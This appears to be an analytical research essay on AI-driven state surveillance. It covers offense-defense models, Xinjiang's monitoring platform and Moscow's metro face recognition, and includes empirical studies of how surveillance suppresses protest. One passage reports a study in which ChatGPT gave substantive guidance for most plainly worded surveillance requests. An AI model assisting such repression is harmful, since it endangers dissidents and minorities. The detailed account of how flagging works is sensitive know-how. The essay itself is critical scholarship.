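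The calculation so far assumes that the protection works perfectly and that nobody tries to stop it. The table shows the total harm up to month 60 when each assumption is relaxed in turn. With no protection, the total would be 48 units.

| Protection starts | Fully effective | Stops 80% of harm | Fully effective, but the state halts its spread in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 6.75 | 15.0 | 24.75 |
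| 12 months earlier | 0.75 | 10.2 | 0.75 |

When protection stops only 80 per cent of the harm, one-fifth of the 48 units, or 9.6, gets through however early the protection starts. Delay adds 80 per cent of the previous figures, which is 5.4 units for the later start and 0.6 for the earlier one. Starting a year sooner therefore saves 4.8 units instead of 6, and one-fifth of the harm continues to get through indefinitely. A developer may have to choose between releasing an 80 per cent tool now and a 90 per cent tool in a year. On these numbers, the early release results in less total harm for about the first four and a half years of harmful use, and the later release does after that. If the design allows it, releasing the tool early and improving it later is better than either.

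The last column shows what happens if the state can block protection. With the later start, only half the population has protection when the state starts blocking it, so half a unit of harm occurs every month from then on. With the earlier start, everybody already has it. The year's head start therefore prevents 24 units of harm by month 60, and that total keeps growing. This assumes the state can't take away protection people already have, which is more plausible for an app on a phone than for a legal right.

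The calculation treats everyone as equally at risk, but surveillance usually targets some people more than others. A messaging app that reaches three-quarters of the population but few trade unionists does little to protect strike organisers. For protection against AI monitoring, it makes more sense to measure coverage among likely targets than among the public.

### Who gains from faster science

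The exposure calculation takes the dates as given, but in Clancy's model of bioterrorism they depend on the pace of science. He starts from the fact that new technology is expensive, so large organisations usually get it first. At its peak the atomic bomb project used about one-thousandth of the American workforce, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons. Since most people don't want to cause mass death, those who do will tend to belong to small groups, which have to wait for new technology to reach them.

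Suppose the stock of technological capabilities grows at rate g each year. Large organisations can use every new capability at once and small groups get it T years later. A share s of capabilities protects and a share o harms. If defenders are large and attackers small, then

protective capabilities ÷ harmful capabilities = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T.

Faster science raises this ratio because defenders gain more new capabilities during the T years that attackers must wait. This is true even if science produces more harmful capabilities than protective ones, although the ratio may then still be below one. Clancy gives no values for g or T, but if T is 20 years, the factor (1 + g)^T is 1.49 when g is 2 per cent and 2.65 when g is 5 per cent.

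AI could help small groups to catch up. If it gives them a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise still be waiting for, the factor becomes 1 ÷ [x + (1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)^T]. With x at one-half, this is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.65), or about 1.45. (Clancy's printed formula has 1 in place of the first x, which doesn't follow from his own definitions and would give 0.84.)

The lag matters a great deal, and 20 years may be much too long. The 20-year gap Clancy mentions is the typical time between a scientific discovery and the technology based on it, whereas AI models that anyone can download are less than a year behind the best. With a lag of six months and 5 per cent growth, the factor is 1.02, so defenders have almost no advantage. Capabilities would have to multiply by about seven every year to bring the factor back to 2.65. Faster science may also shorten the lag. If growth doubled to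 10 per cent and the lag halved to 10 years, the factor would fall slightly, to 2.59.

Clancy put this argument in an appendix after finding that its effect on his estimates was probably small. When he assumed that a year of better science would make the new dangers 0.26 per cent less deadly each year, the value of that year rose by at most 6 per cent. He gives more weight to the possibility that faster science would both start and end the dangerous period sooner, which would leave people exposed for less time.

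Clancy doesn't discuss surveillance, so applying his model to it is an inference beyond his paper. State surveillance reverses the roles, because the watcher is the large organisation with early access and the citizen is the small user who waits. The ratio of protective to harmful capabilities becomes (s ÷ o) ÷ (1 + g)^T. With a 20-year lag, the factor 1 ÷ (1 + g)^T is 0.67 at 2 per cent growth and 0.38 at 5 per cent, so faster science now makes the citizen's position worse. The spread of AI to small users, which weakened the defence against bioterrorism, helps the citizen here. If it gives citizens half of the capabilities they lack, the factor at 5 per cent growth rises from 0.38 to 0.69.

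There are two good reasons not to take these factors literally. The model counts every capability equally, but a single good encryption method can defeat many ways of reading messages. Large organisations can also help protect citizens. A phone company that builds encryption into an update can give hundreds of millions of people an advanced protection at once, which brings T close to zero for that protection. The reversed model therefore gives much stronger support for speeding up tools that large organisations build and citizens receive quickly than for speeding up science in general.

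### What happens when both sides spend more

A government might respond to wider use of encryption by hiring more hackers, and phone makers might then hire more engineers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which side gains when both invest more. In simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, they find that rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

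Their cyberattack model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. For example, a program might have 10 flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, and the defenders repair every one they find. If each side finds two, the attackers can expect to hold 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 usable flaws. If each finds five, they can expect to hold 2.5. At eight each, the number is back to 1.6, and at 10 it is zero. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls because the defenders have already repaired most of what the attackers find.

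Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop nearly all attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find and exploit gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

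Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition of covering every point. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself completely with interceptors because they would get in each other's way. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles get through.

Firefox offers a partial test. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release in April 2026. An earlier model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. That would be the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, but finding more flaws doesn't show that Firefox has reached it. It would be better evidence if a search at least as powerful found very few. Mozilla also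 warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as AI finds old ones.

Other researchers doubt that more investment will reliably favour defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the pattern helps only organisations that invest in defence. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender's early advantage can shrink as its own spending on AI grows, because attackers' AI also erodes defensive AI, and more spending gives it more to erode. Some fields may favour attackers even when defenders have better tools. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that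 an overall verdict on which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

The four conditions are still useful for judging protection against AI monitoring. Encryption meets the first for messages in transit. But to meet the second, someone organising a strike would also have to hide her face from cameras, her location from the phone network, her purchases from the bank, and her messages from anyone who seizes a colleague's unlocked phone. She can hardly do all of this, and one gap may be enough to identify her. Her spending also won't keep pace with the state's. Both sides may therefore keep investing more without ever reaching the stage that favours her, at least while she has to protect herself alone.

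Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has only one round, in which both sides apply all their investment at once, so it can't show how long the middle stage, which favours attackers, will last. They suspect that more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they did not explore this in depth. If they are right, a head start is most valuable when it gets defenders past that stage before attackers begin to invest seriously.

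### A slow response is not always a growing gap

Sienicki and Sienicki show that protection doesn't necessarily fall further behind when AI changes every few months and institutions take years to respond. They define the gap as the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control, so it widens only if capability grows faster than control. A long response time doesn't prove that the gap is widening, because an existing safeguard may already cover the new capability, or someone may postpone using the capability until the response is ready.

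Suppose attackers invent one new method every month and defenders release an update every six months. If each update blocks all six new methods, the number of open methods climbs to six, drops to zero and starts again, so it has no upward trend even though the defenders are always slower. If each update blocks only four, two more methods stay open after every cycle and the gap widens. The gap therefore depends on how much each response covers as well as how often it comes. A city that bans all face searches without a court order doesn't need a new rule for the next five versions of the software, as long as the ban is enforced, while a city that bans one named product may need a new rule at the next release.

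Whether a gap is widening can also depend on how people measure it. In Clancy's model, small groups are always 20 years behind large organisations, which always have 2.65 times as many capabilities, so the gap is constant when measured as a delay or a ratio. But the difference in the number of capabilities grows by 5 per cent a year.

In some models, including the one in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, where both sides keep building up their capabilities, the attacker's lead does compound. To show that this is happening with AI monitoring, researchers would have to measure repeatedly, on comparable scales, what the systems can do and what protections stop. Even then, the direction of change wouldn't settle whether people are safe. The gap could widen for years and stay within a comfortable margin, or it could be intolerable from the beginning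 without ever widening, as it is for someone whose messages the police could always read.

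## Judging what an AI monitoring system can do

AI monitoring has five stages. A government collects data, identifies the people in it, links the records about each person, flags some people as suspicious, and acts on the flags. It can be far ahead at one stage and far behind at another, so the number of cameras it owns is a poor guide to how many dissidents it can find.

| Stage | What AI adds | What still takes people |
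|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Turns video and speech into records that police can search | Installing devices, visiting homes, taking phones |
| Identifying people | Matches a face, voice or number plate in seconds | Building the database of known people, confirming a match |
| Linking records | Joins records that have no ID number in common | Correcting wrong or outdated records |
| Flagging | Reads or scores more material than officials could | Deciding what counts as suspicious |
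| Acting on the flag | Drafts reports, finds the nearest patrol | Questioning, searching and detaining |

### Xinjiang's platform, stage by stage

The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2019, examines a phone app through which officials received the platform's instructions and sent back answers. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. Because they never logged in or connected to the police servers, they could see what officials had to do and record, but not how the central system worked.

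Officials collected much of the data by hand. When they visited homes or stopped people in the street, they typed in each person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour and political affiliation. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly. Other data came from cameras, petrol stations, electricity records and "wifi sniffers", which pick up the codes that phones and computers broadcast. Some checkpoints had gates that collected these codes from people who thought they were only showing their ID cards.

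AI mattered most for identification, because cameras record people without checking their ID cards. But the platform could also recognise someone at a checkpoint by their card or phone, so covering their face would have defeated only one of three methods. Police elsewhere in China have combined methods in the same way. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that in 2022 the authorities traced protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home.

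Linking the records hardly needed AI, because the authorities tied nearly everything to the national ID number. Petrol stations recorded the car's number plate and the driver's ID card, so the platform could detect when the buyer wasn't the car's registered owner. The party command running the region's crackdown sent local officials the results of such comparisons in secret bulletins, some of which later leaked. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, and breaks the total down by place.

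The platform flagged people more crudely than it collected data. As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of the flagging followed "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating a driver who isn't the vehicle's owner. The platform also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad too long or were related to someone with a new phone number. One such rule picked out at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same ID card, according to the Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017). After reviewing published investigations, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) similarly found in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that the platform used advanced computer vision to gather data, but that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom the authorities detained.

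This suggests that delaying the most capable AI would not be enough to prevent such abuses. A state that can collect and link enough data, and has enough police, can do enormous harm with very simple flagging rules.

When the platform flagged someone, it sent an official on an "investigative mission". If the flag was for electricity use, the official chose an explanation from a menu (new appliances, renovation, farming, no explanation) and decided whether the police should look further. For someone recognised at a checkpoint, the code allowed three responses: collect more information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. One official wrote that colleagues had worked until "their eyes are so tired and reddened". The app also scored officials on how well they did these tasks, which let their superiors monitor them too.

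Flags could also restrict people's lives without leading to an arrest. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim said that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall, about a week after police had released him from detention. Officers told him to avoid public places. When he said he had been able to go anywhere the week before, an officer replied that the list was updated every day.

### Documented systems and advertised ones

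In 2016 the state-owned company behind the Xinjiang platform announced that it would flag unusual behaviour to predict terrorism. Judging by the app its subsidiary released in November 2017, the platform relied mostly on fixed rules, many of them about lawful behaviour such as avoiding the front door. Someone who had read only the announcement would have overestimated the technology and known little about its effects on people.

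Leaked records and reverse-engineered software are the best evidence of what a monitoring system can do, because nobody wrote them to impress the public. Procurement documents show what a buyer asked for, which may differ from what arrived. Announcements by police forces and vendors are weaker still. Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on procurement documents and announcements, and warn that officials and companies have a motive to exaggerate, so some of the reported capabilities may be marketing or propaganda.

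Even the number of surveillance cameras in China is uncertain, and there is no comprehensive official figure. A People's Daily magazine boasted of 20 million in 2017, while outside estimates are generally in the hundreds of millions. One report says a single national programme, Skynet, has 600 million.

The "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district shows how different kinds of evidence fit together. Western media reported in 2021 that the system was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. A Shanghai outlet had reported in 2019 that it shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. These figures come from different years and measure different things, but police don't necessarily use every connected camera. A 2023 procurement document for one town in the district specifies software that detects illegal parking and raises an alarm when crowds gather, but not what kind of crowd should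 trigger the alarm. As for results, the police ministry's newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. That is plausible, but a police newspaper has little reason to report mistaken stops.

Face recognition in the Moscow metro has a clearer record of political use. Passengers first encountered the system, called Sfera, as a modern way to pay fares. According to Sania and colleagues, who draw on earlier reports, police had used it by 2022 to detain 141 Moscow residents for protesting. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, recount that the metro's cameras identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019, and that he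 won a privacy ruling at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023.

Sfera could draw on passport databases, so it only had to match a face to a photograph the state already held. The police had decided beforehand whether the passenger was an opponent of the government.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that Iran's government reacted to the protests that began in 2022 by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who break the rules on covering their hair. This is a narrow visual task, and the software doesn't have to predict anything because the offence is visible in the image. But the image alone doesn't identify the woman, so to punish her, the authorities still have to match her to a record and send somebody a penalty. The evidence that the cameras were installed is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how often they lead to the right woman.

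To judge any of these systems properly, an outsider would need to know how many people it scanned, how many it flagged, how many of those flags were correct and how many targets it missed. Moscow's figure of 141 detentions doesn't fully establish any of these numbers. Sania and colleagues found little public information about how anyone had tested the Moscow or Xinjiang systems, whereas outside evaluators had examined British police vans with face recognition and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

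### What language models change

Buterin's worry that AI could free governments from the limits of their officials' attention applies most directly to text. Before language models, software could search people's files and messages but could do little to interpret them. Police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, made residents install an app that compared each file's "hash", a short code computed from the contents, with those of about 50,000 listed files. Human Rights Watch (2023) found from a leaked database that the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018. This method finds only exact copies. Editing a banned video changes its hash, and the list would not include new material such as a recent sermon or a private joke about the president.

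A language model can pick out a joke in a message, translate it, summarise the conversation around it and explain why it might interest the police. Suppose a million people each send 40 messages a day and the police can obtain the text, although end-to-end encryption would prevent them from reading messages intercepted in transit. An officer who reads ten messages a minute for eight hours gets through 4,800, so reading everything would take more than 8,000 officers. If a model does the reading instead and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, it produces about 40,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 830 officers. The model therefore removes about nine-tenths of the labour, and most of the remaining work is checking false alarms.

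It is harder to establish how much of this is already happening. OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has banned, are good evidence of what some officials want. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a category the proposal left undefined. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used either tool.

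OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case, in which a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on a campaign against critics at home and abroad. The reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. Much of this work apparently ran on locally installed open-weight models, and the user named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among those that teams in one province had tried. The user said 300 people in that province worked on the campaign, so the models were helping a large staff rather than replacing it. OpenAI matched some of the propaganda to real posts but couldn't confirm the claims about the models.

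OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

That restraint isn't reliable. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that the public version of ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. The requests weren't a representative sample, so 60 per cent shouldn't be read as a general rate, and much more than a page of guidance is needed to build a working system. Still, the result makes it unwise to generalise from the cases a company chooses to publish about its own product. OpenAI also can't see a police force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and most of the monitoring may take place on such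 systems.

Ryan and colleagues report that many local Chinese police forces announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek to their systems, often for assessing risks, dispatching officers and analysing data. One county force in Gansu province wrote that its version could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. At the end of 2025, Ryan and colleagues judged that such uses were still at a relatively early stage. Any force that wanted to please its superiors had a reason to announce DeepSeek in spring 2025, whether or not its officers found it useful.

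Their evidence on minority languages is more telling, because the state is paying for something the market doesn't provide. They found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models couldn't monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian or Korean effectively, since companies had little reason to build expensive models for such small groups. The Chinese government is therefore supporting special models, and testing some of them, for the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in these languages. Translation software removes the partial privacy people used to have when they spoke a language few officials understood.

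Even online censorship, where AI now does much of the work, still needs people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still hire humans for the cultural and political judgement that their software lacks. They expect this dependence to shrink, which is a safe prediction given how quickly language models are improving.

### The calibration dilemma

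Because AI makes it easy to read large amounts of text, an autocrat may want to use it to search for opponents whom nobody yet suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such searches face a limit, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for how suspicious somebody must look before it flags them. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also produces more false positives, people flagged as threats who aren't. These people take up police time and resent their treatment. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false positives, but the system then misses more opponents.

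When real threats are rare, most of the people a system flags are harmless. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time about both threats and everyone else. On average it catches 9.9 of the ten, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. Only about one flag in a thousand is right because the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait the system is meant to detect, is just one in 100,000. If an officer needs two hours to look into each flag, a single scan creates a week's work for 500 officers.

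Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. The second row of the table assumes a stricter threshold that wrongly flags one person in a thousand but catches only 60 per cent of the threats. The other rows keep the original accuracy and add further checks, counting only people whom every check flags.

| Method | Real threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
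|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate both ways | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| One check with a stricter threshold | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Two fully independent checks | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three fully independent checks | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |
| Two checks, the second repeating a tenth of the first one's mistakes | 9.8 | 1,090 | 0.9% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is wrong if taken literally. A second independent check removes 99 per cent of the false flags while missing almost no additional threats, and a third removes nearly all the rest. Accuracy is also not fixed at 99 per cent. A single check that wrongly flagged one person in a million would do as well as three independent checks that each wrongly flag one in a hundred.

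The practical claim holds up much better, because the gain from a second check depends entirely on the two checks being independent. The last row shows how easily that gain is lost. If the second check repeats one in ten of the first one's mistakes, 1,000 innocent people stay flagged, and new mistakes keep another 90 flagged.

### Can a second check be independent?

When an AI system identifies someone, the result can often be checked against independent evidence. Suppose cameras at a metro station wrongly match one passenger in 100,000 to a wanted person. With a million passengers a day, that is ten false alarms a day, and an officer at the gate can usually settle each one by looking at an identity document, which doesn't depend on the camera's match. An officer can't do the same for someone flagged as a future threat, because no document records whether she will organise a strike next spring.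 A second program would probably judge her from the same data as the first. Anastasopoulos and Lian accordingly treat confirming a known suspect's identity as something AI does well, and searching for unknown suspects as a different kind of task.

The leaked bulletins from Xinjiang show where shared errors come from. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) lists the problems officials met that June when they tried to check people the platform had flagged in the south of the region: people had moved, phones weren't registered in their users' real names, some people carried others' documents, and some used dead people's. Any program that relied on the same registers would make the same mistakes. Human checks weren't always independent either, because police could assume the record was correct when they should have been testing it. One woman told Human Rights Watch that the police had rung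 her mother to ask how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said 11 years, they said it was seven and accused her of lying.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to define a threat before anybody can measure accuracy. The phone searches in Urumqi show this, even though they involved no AI. Out of 1.2 million phones, the app found listed files on about 1,400, or roughly one in 860. By Human Rights Watch's count, 4 per cent of those phones, about 56, held files that called for violence, and another 12 per cent held common religious material. The true share with calls for violence could be higher, since nobody outside the police could identify the files on 48 per cent of those phones, but having such a file doesn't show that its owner was planning anything. The matching was close to perfect, because two different files almost never have the same hash. The fault was in the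 list, which included readings of every chapter of the Quran, so a better algorithm would have found more people who had religious material.

People also adapt to monitoring. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that once people learn which signals attract the police, they use coded language, change their routes or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on their old behaviour becomes less accurate. This argument is sound but has become weaker, because a language model can often work out new slang from context, whereas a keyword list would need updating. States can also treat evasion as suspicious in itself. The Xinjiang platform flagged phones that went "off-grid", along with the use of WhatsApp and virtual private networks, so someone who left her phone at home to avoid one flag could set off another. This produces even more false positives, since phones also break and run out of battery.

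Officials distort the data as well. They may hide alerts if their superiors want to hear that a district is stable, or produce extra ones if their superiors want vigilance. Vendors overstate how reliable their products are. In the worst cases, local officials dictate the system's output. During a bank scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red so that they couldn't travel to protest. A more accurate model of infection would not have prevented these deliberate false positives.

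Linking records lets the police avoid part of the dilemma by searching a smaller group with a higher base rate. Suppose they already know one organiser, and five of the 1,000 people in regular contact with her are involved. The same 99 per cent system would probably catch all five and wrongly flag about ten others. About one flag in three would be right, instead of one in a thousand. Software that fails when it scans everyone can therefore work well for a state that starts from a few known activists and works outwards, which makes a movement's contact lists especially sensitive.

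### Governments that accept the mistakes

The calibration dilemma applies only to rulers who object to punishing innocent people or worry about the consequences. In the example of the million people, the system flags about 1,000 innocent people for each real threat. A ruler who thinks missing one opponent is worse than detaining 1,000 innocent people will act on every flag. Most governments would find this absurd, but some have come close. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect collateral repression to provoke a backlash that eventually forces rulers to relax control, in a cycle they call threshold whiplash. Their main example is the sudden end of China's Covid controls in 2022. This is only moderate support for their theory because, as they note, economic and administrative strain was also mounting, and the government kept detaining protesters while it relaxed the health rules. Judging how much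 monitoring reduces protest in the first place requires separate evidence.

In Xinjiang the authorities acted on flags without waiting for them to be accurate. According to the Command's bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials detained 706 of them (3 per cent) on criminal grounds and sent 15,683 (64 per cent) to "education and training", the official name for the political education camps. They placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain another 5,508. These outcomes add up to 419 fewer than the total, so the individual figures may not be exact. The authorities themselves classed only a small minority of the flagged people as criminal suspects, but most of the rest still lost their freedom.

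The command knew that many people had been flagged because of bad records. It still called the ones who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to try harder to find them, rather than give them the benefit of the doubt.

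## Measuring whether AI monitoring suppresses protest

A state can detain the wrong people and still have fewer protests, so researchers have to measure surveillance's effect on protest separately from its accuracy. This is difficult because governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble. Suppose a tense city that would have had 80 protests in a year buys face recognition and has 50, while a calm city buys nothing and has 20. Someone who only compared the two cities might conclude that face recognition increases protest, even though it prevented 30 protests. Such comparisons can also exaggerate how much surveillance suppresses protest, because a rich, well-run city might buy more technology and have fewer protests for unrelated reasons.

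### Using the weather

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, got around part of this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest but which the police can't control. They studied Chinese prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county, and combined three sets of records:

- **Unrest.** A database compiled from news reports around the world gave them 9,267 events from 2014 to 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to start a boycott.
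- **Purchases.** They had nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.
- **Firms.** A list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms let them pick out the AI contracts. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of them. In one, from 2018, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

The analysis had five steps:

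1. They estimated how much unrest the weather would produce in each prefecture. A statistical procedure searched combinations of 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, for the ones that best predicted unrest. It also used information on whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, because weather alone predicts local unrest poorly. If nobody has any thought of protesting, a clear sky makes no difference.
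2. They checked whether police bought more face recognition in the quarter after weather-driven unrest.
3. They added up the AI contracts that each prefecture's security agencies had signed up to the previous quarter.
4. They compared how much unrest the same favourable weather produced where this stock of contracts was large and where it was small. They allowed for lasting differences between prefectures and for anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter.
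5. They repeated the comparison with AI that public banks, hospitals and schools had bought. If those purchases also went with less unrest, the cause would probably be modern or competent local government, and not policing.

Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), AI contracts in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract compared with an average of 1.7. Counting only unrest that the weather could explain gives a figure of 0.35 to 0.38. That estimate depends partly on random choices within the procedure, but the median over 100 runs was still positive, at 0.24. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more cameras, hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and put a larger share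 of new recruits at desks, which suggests they weren't buying the software just for show.

### How much less unrest

The table shows how much unrest favourable weather produced, in standard deviations, and how much smaller this effect was in prefectures with one standard deviation more of a given variable.

| What the prefecture had more of | Unrest from favourable weather | Reduction | Share removed |
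|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 0.92 | 0.23 | 25% |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.57 | 62% |
| AI outside the security agencies | 0.94 | 0.04 (could be chance) | 5% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | 0.01 (could be chance) | 1% |

A larger stock of police AI therefore removed about a quarter of the unrest that favourable weather would otherwise have produced. Beraja and colleagues put the reduction at half for AI combined with cameras, although the coefficients in their table imply somewhat more. Cameras alone did not effectively reduce unrest.

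These figures are imprecise. With all the economic controls included, police AI reduced unrest by an estimated 28 per cent, but the usual margin of error runs from about 2 to 54 per cent. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that police AI reduced unrest is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about the size of the reduction is much weaker. In quarters with average weather, having more police AI made almost no difference to unrest.

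Unlike the weather, the stock of AI isn't random, so prefectures with a lot of it may differ in other ways that matter. The last two rows of the table rule out technically modern local government and past unrest as explanations for the effect. Local leaders' promotion prospects and police hiring didn't account for it either. However, a police force that buys a lot of face recognition may also recruit informers and visit activists at home, so the purchases could partly be a sign of a determined force. But such a force would presumably buy cameras too, and cameras alone didn't have the same effect.

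The data also have limits. Chinese authorities control the press, though Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that they generally don't censor news of local unrest. The results were also similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. But police who can identify the person filming a protest may also prevent the news report, so some of the measured fall in unrest may be a fall in coverage. The contracts cover only face recognition and end in 2019, before police had capable language models. The main analysis leaves out provincial government contracts, which make up almost 40 per cent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang. The contracts also don't show how well the police used the systems they bought.

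Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". He and his co-authors write that AI is one part of the state's power to coerce, and that they don't consider it the main reason for China's political stability.

### What police contracts did for the firms

The second half of *AI-tocracy* matters more for the order in which technologies arrive. Beraja and colleagues asked whether buying AI for political control also makes the AI better. They took firms that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had just been above the median, and counted the software each firm registered before and after. (Chinese firms have to register new software with a ministry.)

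Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contract, the firms' output had not been growing unusually fast. Output probably increased because a police contract gives a firm money and access to large amounts of government data, and the firm can use what it learns from the data in other products.

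The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but this result rests on few cases, since only 1 per cent of the firms with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The software count is crude because it gives a modest new product the same weight as a major one. Police contracts led to about ten more products than other government contracts in places with similar unrest. When the researchers adjusted for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They regard this last adjustment as too strict, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps.

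The two halves form a loop in which unrest leads police to buy face recognition, the purchases help firms improve it, and the better software helps police suppress unrest. Nobody has measured the whole loop, in particular whether the additional software that came out of these contracts prevented further protests. But even the first two links mean that sales for a harmful use of AI can help fund its improvement, whereas protective tools rarely have a customer as large as a national police system. Delaying police purchases by a year might therefore delay later versions of the software as well.

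### Arrests before the protest

A fall in protest doesn't show how the police achieved it. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) looked at arrests and public spending in about 3,000 Chinese counties.

In Xu's theory, dictators can keep discontented people quiet by providing clinics, pensions and other benefits to everyone, or by locking up the people most likely to organise against them. Benefits for everyone are expensive, but they keep moderate opponents from joining radical ones. Locking up the radicals would be cheaper, but they are hard to identify because people hide opinions that could put them in prison. Surveillance makes identifying them easier, so Xu predicted that it would lead to more targeted arrests and less spending on the general public.

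To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system that China's police ministry introduced in phases. The first phase consisted of population databases, internet monitoring and ID scanners in places such as hotels and railway stations. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who travels to a higher authority to complain about local officials) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Some counties got each phase earlier than others, so Xu could compare changes in arrests and spending between counties with and without it.

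After the first phase, counties with the system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have. The two figures come from statistical methods that err in opposite directions, so the true figure probably lies between them. For the second phase, Xu used a database of 4,531 people detained for political reasons between 2006 and 2017. Counties that piloted the cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, and Xu describes the change as almost a doubling. The result was much the same without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

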